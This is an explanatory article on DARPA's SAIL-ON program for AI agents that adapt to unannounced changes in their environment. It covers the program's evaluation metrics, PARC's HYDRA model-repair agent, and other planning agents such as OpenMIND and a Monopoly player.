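# Agents built for DARPA's SAIL-ON program, including PARC's method of model revision

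## What was SAIL-ON, and how were its agents tested?

SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) was a research program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It ran from 2019 to 2023 and paid outside teams to build software agents that keep working when their environment changes without warning.

DARPA announced the program on 14 February 2019 in *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*. The program manager, Ted Senator, asked readers to imagine that the rules of chess changed in the middle of a game, for example if the board grew or rooks started to move like bishops. People notice such changes and adjust, but AI systems of the time kept applying their old methods until someone retrained them, and retraining takes data that an army may be unable to collect. Self-driving cars had learned from tens of millions of miles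 on roads with known rules, and Senator thought it impractical to gather that much data for vehicles that drive off-road in hostile territory. He wanted agents that would recognize a change, work out what it was, adapt their response and then update their model of the world.

SAIL-ON has ended, but AI agents still struggle with unexpected changes. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that undisclosed changes to the software environment cut GPT-5.5's success rate on one set of command-line tasks from 93.2% to 71.7%.

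### Planning and reinforcement learning

Many SAIL-ON agents used planning, reinforcement learning or a mixture of the two, and a sudden change hurts them in different ways.

A planning agent has a planning model that explicitly describes the available actions, the conditions each one requires and the effects it has. A program called a planner searches this model for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. In the video game Angry Birds, where the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs sheltering in buildings, the model might contain the equations of a bird's flight, which the planner would use to choose a launch angle. Older planning languages could represent changes to the world only as results of the agent's own actions. PDDL+, the language used by the HYDRA agent from the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), can also represent events, such as a bird striking a block, and continuous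 processes, such as the bird's flight.

A reinforcement learning agent usually has no such description. It plays the game repeatedly, receives rewards for good outcomes and learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Anything it has learned about gravity is implicit in that policy.

If gravity changes, the planner uses a wrong equation and the learned policy misses its targets. The planning model is easier to fix because it represents gravity explicitly. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) make this the main argument for HYDRA's design in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*. The learned policy needs more training, and Langley (2019) objected in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* that reinforcement learning's millions of repeated runs are impractical for physical machines when no simulator exists.

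### Who built what, and why the novelties stayed hidden

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, divided the work among contracted teams, which DARPA calls performers. Some would each write software to inject changes into one test environment, and others would build agents. A government team would check the results and try the agents on a military problem.

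DARPA chose ten agent teams and six evaluation teams, according to *Introduction to open-world AI* (2025), an overview by Holder, Langley, Senator and colleagues. The agent teams included PARC, Charles River Analytics (with an agent called Coltrane) and a group at Tufts University. Among the evaluation teams, the Australian National University ran the Angry Birds environment, the University of Texas at Dallas ran Minecraft and the University of Southern California ran Monopoly. Washington State University supplied the pole-balancing and smart-home environments.

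DARPA criticized earlier researchers for testing their agents on changes they had invented themselves. A builder who knows that gravity will change can make gravity adjustable, and the test then measures the builder's foresight more than the agent's ability to adapt. So the program separated the agents' developers from the evaluators who devised the changes, and required every agent to work in several environments. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, compare the arrangement to a double-blind experiment. Because of this separation, the developers of OTACON, a smart-home agent, could not know that the evaluators had decided against introducing new kinds of household activity, so they equipped the agent to handle them.

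Holder, Langley and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy makes the results hard for outside reviewers to verify. Agent teams also needed changes to practice on, and DARPA expected them to write their own. A good score on a team's own changes is weaker evidence than a good score in the blind evaluation.

### What counts as a novelty

DARPA's solicitation defined novelty broadly, as a situation that violates stated or unstated assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. The narrower working definition was a sudden, unannounced and lasting change. Holder, Eaves and colleagues use this definition in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* to distinguish novelty from outliers and gradual drift. An outlier is an isolated odd observation, after which things go on as before. Gradual drift lasts, but it usually happens slowly enough for an agent to discard old data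 and retrain.

Ordinary randomness is not a novelty, because it is part of the environment from the start. Mohan and colleagues count a change in the odds as a novelty, but not an unlikely result under the old odds. In Monopoly, adding a third die would be a novelty, but rolling three double sixes in a row with the usual two dice would not.

Some changes make no difference to the player. On the US Monopoly board, Boardwalk and Park Place share a color, and a player must own both before building on either. Kejriwal and Thomas point out that if only Boardwalk changes color, its owner can build on it at once, and a good agent should do so. If both change to the same new color, an agent that cannot adapt can play as before. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) excluded such changes from *NovPhy*, a set of physics puzzles based on Angry Birds, by using only novelties that no solution can avoid.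 That made detection trivial, because an agent only had to notice that its usual shot had stopped working.

Suppose gravity weakens between two levels of Angry Birds, and the birds begin to overshoot. Detection is recognizing that the birds overshoot because the game has changed, not because of bad aim. Characterization is working out that the cause is gravity and not, for instance, a faster slingshot, which would also carry the birds too far. Accommodation is changing the agent's model or behavior so that the birds hit the pigs again. In Mohan and colleagues' formal version, the agent's model D approximates the environment E until a novelty turns E into E′. The agent then detects that the environment is now E′, characterizes the difference between E and E′ in terms of the elements of D, and accommodates the novelty by replacing D with a model D′ that approximates E′. This version suits agents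 that have an explicit model, but the program's performance scores did not depend on how an agent recovered.

A working group within the program sorted novelties into eight types. The chess examples below come from Holder, Langley and colleagues, and the smart-home ones from Holder, Eaves and colleagues.

| Type | In chess | In a smart home |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board gains columns | Extra sensors start working |
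| Agents | The opponent adopts a new opening | The resident's routine jumps ahead by weeks or months |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | Another person's behavior appears in the data |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | All the sensors in one room go dead |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece costs the agent one of its own | Visitors arrive |
| Rules | All pieces advance one square every three turns | Cold makes the motion sensors fire at random |
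| Goals | Winning requires capturing one piece of each type | The resident pretends to go out |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | The day's activities speed up |

The program started with objects in its first phase and reached rules, goals and events only in its third (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023, *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*). The names of the types vary slightly between papers. The 2025 overview calls the sixth type "environment", and the HYDRA paper lists attribute, class, action, interaction, activity, constraints, goals and processes. The HYDRA paper includes a change of gravity under constraints, which corresponds to the program's rules.

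### The test environments

In the three-dimensional version of CartPole, the agent must keep a pole upright on a cart for 200 steps by pushing the cart in any of four directions. Science Birds is a research version of Angry Birds with two-dimensional Newtonian physics. The agent must destroy every pig in a level.

The Polycraft task takes place in a version of Minecraft. The agent has to gather materials, trade with other characters and craft a pogo stick before time runs out. Rivals compete for the same resources, and things the agent needs may be in unexplored rooms. In Monopoly, the agent plays against three programmed opponents and has to deal with the randomness of dice and shuffled cards as well as any novelty.

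In smart-home activity recognition, the agent only observes. It reads motion, door, light and temperature sensors and identifies the resident's current activity from a list of 11, including cooking, sleeping and taking medicine. The data derive from four real homes.

The program also used the first-person shooter VizDoom, image recognition tasks and a military simulation. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three environments and the military simulation.

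### One trial, step by step

An agent trains beforehand on normal episodes only, an episode being one complete attempt at the task, such as a game of Monopoly or a level of Science Birds. In 2022 Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, wrote down the procedure for what follows:

1. The agent begins in its trained state, with nothing carried over from earlier trials, and plays a run of normal episodes. It does not know how many there will be.
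2. The evaluators' software switches on a novelty. Nobody tells the agent, and the novelty stays until the trial ends.
3. For every episode, before and after the change, the agent states how probable it thinks it is that a change has occurred. An estimate above a set threshold counts as a report of novelty.
4. The agent plays the remaining episodes and adapts if it can, while the evaluators record its task score.

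For comparison, a baseline agent, a strong conventional player with no mechanism for handling novelty, faces the same sequence. Trial lengths differ by environment. A Monopoly trial in the program's evaluation ran for 100 games, according to *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021). A smart-home trial covered 200 days, with the novelty introduced at a random point between days 30 and 50, and evaluators ran 90 trials for each type of novelty.

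### How the program scored an agent

Three of the program's measures concern detection. CDT is the fraction of trials that are correctly detected, meaning the agent reports novelty after the change and never before it. FP is the fraction of trials with at least one false positive, a report of novelty before the change. FN-CDT is the number of changed episodes that pass before the agent reports, counted only over correctly detected trials. An agent can keep its CDT high by waiting until it is very sure, but this worsens its FN-CDT.

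The rest concern performance, which may be games won, points or accuracy, depending on the task. Holder, Langley and colleagues define two quantities, novelty reaction performance (NRP) and performance task improvement (PTI):

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}} \qquad\qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

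Here P is performance, α is the agent under test, β is the baseline agent, and "pre" and "post" mean before and after the change. The program computed both measures over all the changed episodes and over the first tenth of them. It also computed PTI over the last tenth, to see how well the agent did by the end.

In an invented example, an agent plays four Science Birds trials, each with 10 normal levels followed by 20 under weaker gravity. In the first trial, it reports novelty on the third changed level, after missing two. In the second, it reports novelty on the seventh, after missing six. In the third, it raises a false alarm on a normal level, and in the fourth it never reports novelty. CDT is 2/4, or 50%, and FP is 1/4, or 25%. FN-CDT is the average of 2 and 6, which is 4 levels.

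Suppose the same agent clears 60% of the changed levels across the four trials, while the baseline agent clears 80% of the normal levels and 40% of the changed ones. NRP is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, so the agent performs three quarters as well after the change as the baseline agent did before it. PTI is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40) = 0.60, where 0.5 would be a tie with the baseline agent. Levels cleared in the fourth trial count in full, even though the agent never detected the change there.

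### The case against accuracy, precision and recall

Pinto and colleagues argued in 2022 that simply counting how many episodes an agent correctly labels as novel or normal is misleading, because the episodes come in a fixed order and there can be far more of one kind than the other. In a trial with 10 normal episodes and 100 changed ones, an agent that reports novelty in every episode is right about 100 of the 110, an accuracy of 91%, without having detected any change.

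They supported the argument with their own experiment in Angry Birds, running two agents on 18 novelties with 50 trials each. On one novelty, an agent scored 93% accuracy even though it raised false alarms in 16% of its trials. In another pair of cases, the agents had the same accuracy (0.35) and recall (0.29), and precision was undefined for both because they reported nothing in some trials, but one correctly detected novelty in 74% of its trials and the other in 44%. These measures also don't record how long detection took.

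Pinto and colleagues instead proposed CDT, along with the average delay before detection, which the program called FN-CDT, and the share of trials with a false alarm, which it called FP.

To measure performance, they started from a version of NRP that differs from the program's later one. Their version divides the agent's performance after the change by the sum of that figure and the baseline's performance before the change, so an agent that matches the baseline scores 0.5 instead of 1. The invented agent above would score 0.43 on their scale and 0.75 on the program's, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

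Either version also depends on whether the novelty makes the task harder or easier. In one of their cases, an agent scored only 0.12, which looked like a collapse. The same agent scored 0.74 when compared with the baseline agent on the last stretch of the same changed levels, because the novelty had hurt the baseline far more. They therefore recommended this second comparison, which has the same formula as the program's PTI over the last tenth. They also suggested comparing an agent's final performance with its own performance just after the change, though a score of 0.5 on that measure can mean either that the agent adapted at once or that it never adapted. That measure is not in the program's final list of eight.

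In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) planned to reuse the detection and reaction measures for the military simulation, and added a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the mission's result. An agent earned 0.5 if it detected the novelty and understood just enough about it to justify calling off the mission.

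## How does PARC's agent revise its model, and how well did it work?

HYDRA is a planning agent that corrects its own planning model when events stop matching its predictions. Shiwali Mohan, Wiktor Piotrowski, Roni Stern, Matthew Klenk, Johan de Kleer and colleagues developed it at PARC, which later became part of the research institute SRI International. *Model-Based Novelty Adaptation for Open-World AI*, a 2020 paper by Klenk, Piotrowski and colleagues, gives the agent's full name as Hypothesis-Guided Model Revision over Multiple Aligned Representations.

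The method comes from automated fault diagnosis. A diagnosis program compares a machine's behavior with a model of how the machine should work, and looks for the broken part that would explain the difference. De Kleer co-wrote a well-known program of this kind, the General Diagnosis Engine, in 1987. HYDRA instead takes the environment's behavior as correct and looks for the fault in its own model.

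Planning agents commonly respond to a failed plan by making a new one from the current state. HYDRA does this too when the cause is ordinary randomness. In Polycraft, the number of logs from breaking down a tree varies, and HYDRA's model assumes the maximum, so the agent plans again whenever it gets fewer. After a novelty, though, a new plan uses the same outdated model and is likely to fail in the same way.

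### Planning, acting and comparing

At the start of a Science Birds level, HYDRA translates what it observes into PDDL+ facts, such as the position and size of each pig. It adds assumed values for what it cannot observe, such as 9.8 for gravity and 10 life points for a pig. It then picks a pig to aim at, and a planner called Nyx searches for a shot that will hit it. HYDRA takes the shot and records the sequence of states that follows, called the trajectory. Afterwards it simulates the same plan with its planning model and compares the predicted trajectory with the recorded one.

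This comparison is one of three monitors that look for novelty. Another checks for unknown objects. Polycraft labels every object, so HYDRA only looks for unfamiliar labels there. In Science Birds, it receives outlines and colors, and a classifier trained on 13,198 examples sorts the objects into 13 known types. If the classifier is less than 65% confident of an object's type, HYDRA treats the object as new. Mohan and colleagues report 100% accuracy on six kinds of level with new objects, but also describe a new orange bird that the classifier misclassified as a red one.

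The third monitor, reward divergence, uses a neural network trained on about 15,000 examples from normal Science Birds levels to predict the score a shot should earn. A large gap between the predicted and actual scores suggests novelty. Mohan and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well this gap separated changed levels from normal ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 when gravity stopped acting on the birds, and about 0.86 when a magician turned objects into pigs. For five of the nine novelties, including a new type of block and a storm that pushed the birds, it was only 0.53 to 0.55, so the reward monitor alone would miss many changes.

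HYDRA combines the monitors with hand-written rules. In Science Birds, it declares a novelty whenever it detects an unknown object, and responds by shooting a bird at the object. Otherwise, it declares a novelty only if one of the other monitors exceeds its threshold for more than three episodes in a row. This guards against false positives, but HYDRA therefore cannot report a change in gravity before the fourth changed level. In CartPole++, the three-dimensional version of CartPole, HYDRA uses only the trajectory comparison.

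### The inconsistency score

The trajectory comparison produces the inconsistency score, C. For a trajectory of T steps,

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\gamma^{i}\,\lVert s_i-\hat{s}_i\rVert$$

Here $s_i$ is the observed state at step i, $\hat{s}_i$ is the predicted state, and the double bars mean the distance between them. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later steps count less. Small errors from sensor noise and rounding build up over an episode, and without the discount they could dominate the score even when nothing has changed. With γ at 0.9, a gap of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the sum at step 1 but only 0.012 at step 20.

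If C exceeds a threshold, HYDRA starts model repair. The CartPole++ model is nearly exact, so its designers could set the threshold at 0.009. The Science Birds model is much rougher, and HYDRA uses a different score there. It adds 50 points for each pig whose survival or death the model predicted wrongly, plus the difference between the bird's predicted and observed maximum heights. The threshold is 10, so one wrong prediction about a pig is enough to start repair. In Polycraft, the score mostly counts differences in the number of objects, and the threshold is 2.

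### Searching for a repair

Mohan and colleagues call the repair method heuristic search-based model repair. Each candidate repair is a hypothesis about what has changed, for instance that gravity is now stronger by 2. HYDRA tests the hypothesis by making that change in the model, simulating the plan it carried out, and computing C again. If the hypothesis is right, the new prediction should match the recorded trajectory. HYDRA can test many hypotheses against one recorded episode without playing another, which is a large part of why it needs so little experience.

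In an early demonstration in Science Birds, Klenk and colleagues set gravity far too high in HYDRA's model, so the planner could find no shot strong enough to reach the pig. The agent instead fired a bird at an arbitrary steep angle. It used that one bird's path to find a gravity value much closer to the true one, and the next shot it planned hit the pig.

The search works as follows:

1. HYDRA starts with an empty repair, which leaves the model as it is.
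2. It extends the most promising repair found so far by one small change, trying each available change in turn. A change raises or lowers one parameter by a fixed step.
3. It simulates each extended repair and ranks it by a weighted sum of its inconsistency score and the number of changes it contains. Of two repairs that fit equally well, the shorter one ranks higher.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a repair brings C below the threshold.

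In one CartPole++ experiment, Mohan and colleagues raised the cart's mass from 1 to 10, so HYDRA's pushes moved the cart less than its model predicted. The model has 14 adjustable parameters, including pole length, gravity and the force of a push in each direction. The search can raise or lower each one, which gives 28 possible first changes. Cart mass changes in steps of 1, so the search has to raise it nine times to reach 10. HYDRA found this repair and changed no other parameter, and C fell to 0.0068.

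With 28 choices at every step, there are about 10 trillion sequences of nine changes, though many of them amount to the same repair. Because of the ranking, HYDRA tried only a tiny fraction of them, and the general search took 19 seconds on a laptop. A focused version, in which a repair can only repeat the same change to one parameter, took 1.34 seconds on average, but it cannot represent a novelty that alters two parameters at once.

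### Results in CartPole++

Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA themselves, outside the program's blind evaluation. For the heavier cart, they ran 10 trials of 30 episodes each and introduced the novelty after the seventh episode. They compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair and with two versions of a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning agent whose neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. One DQN kept its old policy and the other kept learning.

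All four agents performed almost perfectly before the change. Afterwards, the two planning agents fell to about 40% of the maximum reward and the two DQNs to about 20%. HYDRA recovered to nearly 100% in as few as 6 episodes, while the planning agent without repair stayed low, so the recovery came from the repair. The learning DQN needed 300 episodes to reach about 40%. That figure must come from a longer run than the 30-episode trials, but Mohan and colleagues do not describe one.

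The comparison with the DQN favors HYDRA in one respect, because HYDRA started with correct equations for the cart and pole and a list of parameters that might change, including cart mass. The DQN had to relearn the effect of the extra mass from rewards. The result supports using explicit models, but their advantage depends on someone having written a good one.

HYDRA also recovered within a few episodes when the force of its pushes doubled or quadrupled. When the force doubled from 10 newtons to 20, HYDRA estimated it at 20 or 21. When the force quadrupled, HYDRA sometimes chose a wrong repair at first, because several explanations can fit a single episode, but it corrected itself after more episodes.

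When gravity rose from 9.81 to 20, HYDRA's performance barely dropped and it attempted no repair. At 40, it made a single repair attempt in 30% of trials. At 80, the pole was uncontrollable even with a perfect model, and HYDRA kept attempting repairs without success.

In an earlier test on ordinary two-dimensional CartPole, the agent recovered more slowly, taking around 20 episodes, averaged over 5 trials. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, which used two novelties. One changed pole length and gravity, and the other changed pole length and cart mass. The two example repairs in the paper each change only one parameter, adding 0.3 to the pole length or 1.0 to gravity, so neither fully describes either novelty.

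One of the team's main claims is that people can read what the agent has learned. In *Self-monitoring Adaptive AI Agents Operating in Open Worlds* (2024), Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues argue that explicit repairs allow human experts to assess and validate the agent's changes. An expert can read a repair such as "gravity +1.0", whereas no one can read a DQN's weights that way. But a repair only has to bring the predictions close enough to the observations, and an incorrect explanation can sometimes do that.

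### Science Birds and the pogo stick

In Science Birds, Mohan and colleagues strengthened gravity so that birds fell short. The change again came after the seventh episode, and over 5 trials of 30 episodes, HYDRA regained its earlier performance by episode 28. The time HYDRA took to find a useful repair varied a lot between trials. The experiment had no version without repair for comparison, but the inconsistency score jumped when gravity changed and fell as HYDRA revised its gravity parameter, which suggests that the repair was responsible for the recovery.

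Some novelties instead require the agent to do its tasks in a different order. HYDRA normally shoots first at the pig it can hit with the lowest launch angle. In one changed level, hitting the lower pig brought down a wooden platform, and the falling blocks shielded the other pig from any further shot. HYDRA uses a crude remedy, moving the task at the top of its list to the bottom. In 5 trials, an agent without this remedy stopped winning, while the agent with it recovered to a success rate of roughly 50%. It had found the right order, but the shot at the pig on the platform succeeded only about half the time, and with two birds for two pigs, a single miss lost the level.

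In the pogo-stick experiment, trees began to yield two, three or five times as many logs, a novelty that let the agent craft a pogo stick with fewer actions. HYDRA updated its model after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to about 15,000. Mohan and colleagues did not run an agent without repair in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from repair and how much from the extra logs. An agent that merely replanned from its current inventory might also have saved some actions once it had those logs.

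### What the designers chose in advance

Outside research groups created the novelties in these tests, but Mohan and colleagues selected the ones they expected HYDRA to handle. For example, they chose the heavier cart because an agent that does not understand the change would find the system hard to control. They report that HYDRA accommodated two of their eight types of novelty (changed attributes and changed global constraints) and detected two more (new classes of object and new interactions). The environments had no examples of two other types, new actions and new goals.

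The designers also picked the thresholds, the adjustable parameters and the size of each step by hand. A low threshold turns noise into false positives and a high one hides real changes, so they set the thresholds by studying normal episodes. Making every number in the model adjustable would make the search too slow, so in Science Birds they let it change only gravity, the birds' velocity and the pigs' life points.

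DARPA's complaint about builders' foresight applies here, since HYDRA's designers made gravity adjustable and then tested the agent on changes in gravity. The experiments show that repair works quickly when HYDRA can adjust the right parameter, but they don't show how often it could do so for a novelty its designers hadn't foreseen.

HYDRA can change the values in its model but not the model's structure. In 2020, Klenk and colleagues listed novelties that would need structural changes, such as wind, which requires a new process, or a rule that only explosions kill pigs, which requires a new precondition. Mohan and colleagues still described such changes as future work. They also don't guarantee that the search will find a correct repair, or any repair, because a novelty can have arbitrary effects.

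HYDRA's tests allowed only one lasting novelty per trial. Mohan and colleagues defend this limit with an argument from fault diagnosis. When parts fail independently, two failures at once are much rarer than one. If each has a 1% chance, both occur together once in 10,000 cases. Double faults are also far harder to diagnose. The argument is reasonable for wear in a machine, but weaker where one change causes another, a case the team excluded, or where an opponent deliberately changes several things together.

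### A military simulation

In 2024 Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues extended HYDRA to air missions in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*. Aircraft had to destroy an enemy radar station while avoiding surface-to-air missiles. Several aircraft now acted at once and in continuous time, so HYDRA could no longer match predicted and observed states step by step. Instead, it compared only the final states and weighted the loss of an aircraft heavily.

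Chao and colleagues also gave the agent a memory of past repairs. If bad weather ruins a mission, a storm almost anywhere along the route would explain the failure. HYDRA records which locations it has already tried and tests a different one after the next battle. In one campaign it took three repairs to locate a storm three grid cells from the aircraft's starting point.

Each campaign had 20 battles, with a novelty starting at a random one. The baseline was the same agent without detection or repair. These are the results in the more realistic of two simulators:

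| Novelty | Target destroyed after the change: baseline | Target destroyed after the change: HYDRA | HYDRA's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles reach farther | 0% | 9% | 22% |
| Target is harder to destroy | 0% | 64% | 17% |
| Severe weather on the route | 0% | 71% | 0% |

HYDRA helped a great deal with the tougher target and the weather. Against longer-range missiles, it rarely completed the mission, but 64% of its aircraft survived, compared with none for the baseline. In a fourth case, the target was near a site that the aircraft must not hit, so the right decision was to call off the mission. HYDRA cut the rate at which the aircraft destroyed the site from 100% to 5%.

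Before any change, HYDRA destroyed the target in 78% of battles in the missile-range test and 83% in the tougher-target test, while the baseline destroyed it in every battle in both tests. The shortfalls of 22 and 17 points equal HYDRA's false-positive rates, which suggests that it failed normal missions because it repaired a model that was not broken. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their model did not yet cover all the simulator's normal randomness.

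In the simpler simulator, HYDRA detected every novelty without false positives, but some of its explanations were wrong. When advanced enemy jets appeared and shot down its aircraft, HYDRA concluded that the range of the ground missiles had increased. The aircraft then kept farther from the missile site and also happened to avoid the jets.

These tests were also not fully blind. Chao had co-written *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, which supplied the categories of novelty, and the parameters the team made adjustable included missile range, target toughness and weather zones.

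### From adjusting numbers to learning equations

Mohan and Stern later worked on a method that addresses some of HYDRA's limits. *Adapting to Novelties in Numeric Planning* (Aharoni, Benyamin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search over fixed steps with linear regression. In one test task, an expedition, each move normally uses one unit of supplies. HYDRA could raise that amount to two in its model if its designers had made the number adjustable, but it could not discover that the amount now depends on the sled's capacity, because that requires a new formula.

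The regression method records the states before and after each action whose result the model predicted wrongly, and fits an equation to them. It tries equations with only the mispredicted variable, with all variables, and with products and powers of variables. It keeps the one that fits best, preferring fewer variables in a tie. Aharoni and colleagues tested the method on nine novelties in each of four planning tasks. It learned 27 of the 36 novelties exactly, usually within 11 problems. A version restricted to the mispredicted variable learned only 11 of the novelties exactly. As with HYDRA, an incomplete repair was sometimes enough to solve problems.

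They compared the method with an agent that made no repairs, but not with HYDRA. Their setting was also easier in some ways because the agent could observe everything, actions had no random outcomes, and only the numerical effects of actions changed.

Other researchers have since tried using language models to repair planning models. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) asked language models to correct faulty planning models so that certain test plans would work and others would fail. The best language model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.87, compared with 0.49 for a conventional symbolic method. But its repairs passed only 82% of the tests on average, so an agent relying on them would still have to check each one.

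## How did other planning agents work out what had changed?

HYDRA looks for the change to its model that makes its predictions match its observations again. Other SAIL-ON planning agents put either less effort or much more into explaining a novelty. OpenMIND mostly looked for behavior that worked. A Monopoly agent from Arizona State University and Tufts University updated its record of prices and odds. Coltrane weighed many possible explanations at once.

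### OpenMIND

In *OpenMIND*, a 2021 presentation from the research company SIFT, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues describe an agent that adds a way of responding to surprises to an existing planner, Metric-FF. After a surprise, such as a failed plan, a goal for which the planner finds no plan, or an object of an unknown type, OpenMIND forms a hypothesis about the novelty, such as "this object is a useful tool for breaking trees". It derives a testable guess from this hypothesis, such as "breaking a tree with this object costs less", and keeps or rejects the guess depending on the result.

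Axes in Polycraft show why the testing matters. Every action there deducts points, and breaking a tree deducts fewer with an axe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent loses 10 points breaking a tree by hand and 6 with an axe, and that a pogo stick takes five trees. An axe then saves 20 points per game, so an agent that starts with one should use it. But if the agent has only the recipe and would lose 30 points making the axe, it should ignore the recipe, because making the axe would leave it 10 points worse off each game. In the real environment, too, making an axe deducted more points than the axe could save in a game. OpenMIND has a tactic for each case. It can prefer a particular tool for an action, or pursue an extra goal, such as making an axe, before the usual one.

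Its other tactics are cruder. The agent stops trying to break a block that never breaks, and if new fences surround the trees, it breaks them. If a recipe fails, it tries rotating the recipe in case it has misperceived the layout. If a Science Birds level continues when no pigs are visible, it shoots at anything.

None of these tactics requires the agent to know why the environment changed. Musliner and colleagues concluded that very general strategies that use little knowledge can be effective without an explanatory model. They thought some random behavior would have got their agent past certain obstacles in Science Birds even if the agent had not detected a change.

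HYDRA's designers took the opposite approach. A repair such as "gravity +1.0" corrects every later shot at any angle, whereas a rule against hitting one block helps only with that block. But that repair depends on the designers' foresight, unlike breaking whatever stands in the way. In 2021 OpenMIND could not yet revise the effects of an action, for example when a tree starts to yield more than one log. HYDRA handled that novelty after a single episode.

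Musliner and colleagues say OpenMIND's results were generally improving in the program's blind evaluations at months 12 and 18. In its summary of a later research award, listed in the awards database Inknowvation, SIFT says the agent met the program's targets for detection and adaptation in three environments. This is the company's own account, and meeting the targets does not show which tactics were responsible.

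### How false alarms can raise a detection score

OpenMIND's Science Birds version once included a detector that reported novelty semi-randomly. When the team removed it, false positives fell, but so did the share of correctly detected trials. Musliner and colleagues explained that false positives raise that share when most trials contain a novelty.

A little arithmetic shows how. Suppose a detector ignores the game and reports novelty with probability p in each episode. In a trial with k normal episodes followed by m changed ones, its chance of a correct detection is:

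$$P(\text{correct detection}) = (1-p)^k\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^m\bigr]$$

If p is 5% and a trial has 10 normal episodes and 20 changed ones, this useless detector "correctly" detects novelty in 38% of trials and raises a false alarm in 40%.

Adding random reports to a real detector corrects some trials that it would have missed and spoils some that it would have got right. With the same numbers, and a real detector that reports a change either immediately or never, the random reports raise the score only if the real detector catches fewer than about 49% of the changes. A longer normal stretch lowers the random detector's own score, which drops to 8% with 40 normal episodes. A high share of correctly detected trials therefore means little without the false-positive rate.

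### A Monopoly player that looks one move ahead

The agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* makes no long plans. One roll of the dice or one rival's purchase can wreck a plan in Monopoly, and the evaluators allowed three hours per game, too little for a thorough search. So the agent considers each possible move, works out the state the move would lead to, and scores that state:

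$$V(s) = M_{\text{assets}} + R_s + R_l + M_{\text{monopoly}}$$

The first term is the value of the agent's unmortgaged property. $R_s$ is the rent it expects to collect over the next five turns minus the rent it expects to pay, given the odds of the dice. $R_l$ is a similar estimate for five laps of the board, assuming players are equally likely to land on every property. The last term is the rent from the best color group the agent could complete, halved for each property it still lacks. If a full group of three would bring in $1,000, holding two of the properties counts for $500 and holding one counts for $250. Before choosing the move with the highest score, the agent discards any that would leave it without enough cash to survive a bad card or a high rent.

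The agent monitors the values used in this formula. It reads some, such as rents, from the game state and infers others, such as what the bank pays for a property, from the results of actions. For the dice, it counts the rolls and revises its estimate of each number's probability. If the evaluators add a die, the agent uses the new odds to calculate $R_s$ and values properties differently on its next move. Kejriwal and Thomas point out that extra dice make a player less likely to land on two properties of the same color in succession, so a monopoly earns less.

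An independent evaluator ran the blind tests against three baseline players. The labels in the table come from an early version of the program's list of novelties. CN (class novelty) means new kinds of object or action, AN (attribute novelty) means changed values such as rents or mortgage rates, and RN (representation novelty) means changes to the positions or color sets of properties. "Detected" means the same as the later measure CDT.

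| Novelty | Detected: agent | Detected: best competitor | Games won: agent | Games won: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| CN, easy | 40% | 20% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| CN, medium | 46.7% | 20% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| CN, hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| AN, easy | 90.3% | 80% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| AN, medium | 90% | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| AN, hard | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
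| RN, easy | 52% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| RN, medium | 32% | 13.3% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| RN, hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent won more games than its best competitor in every category except hard class novelties. It won 28.9% of those games, barely above the 25% expected with four equal players. The evaluators kept the novelties secret, so the team could not say what had gone wrong.

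Detection had little to do with winning. The agent detected 48% of the hard class novelties and did badly, but it detected only 32% of the hard representation novelties and won more often than in the normal game. One likely reason is that its scoring formula uses current values from the game whether or not the agent reports a change. Its lead over competitors also comes partly from skill at Monopoly, since it was already 13 points ahead before any novelty was introduced.

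### Finding the new value by logic

Two years later, an overlapping team went further in characterizing changes. Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) used answer set programming in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*. In this approach, the programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds every set of facts that satisfies them.

Their example is the fine for leaving jail. Under the usual rules, a player with $500 would have $450 after paying the $50 fine, but the agent observes $477. The agent removes the fixed fine from its rules, lets the fine take any whole value from 1 to 500, and discards every value that contradicts the observation, which leaves only $23. HYDRA would have to reach that number step by step through trial repairs, whereas the solver checks the whole range at once. Both methods still need a designer to identify the fine as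 something that might change.

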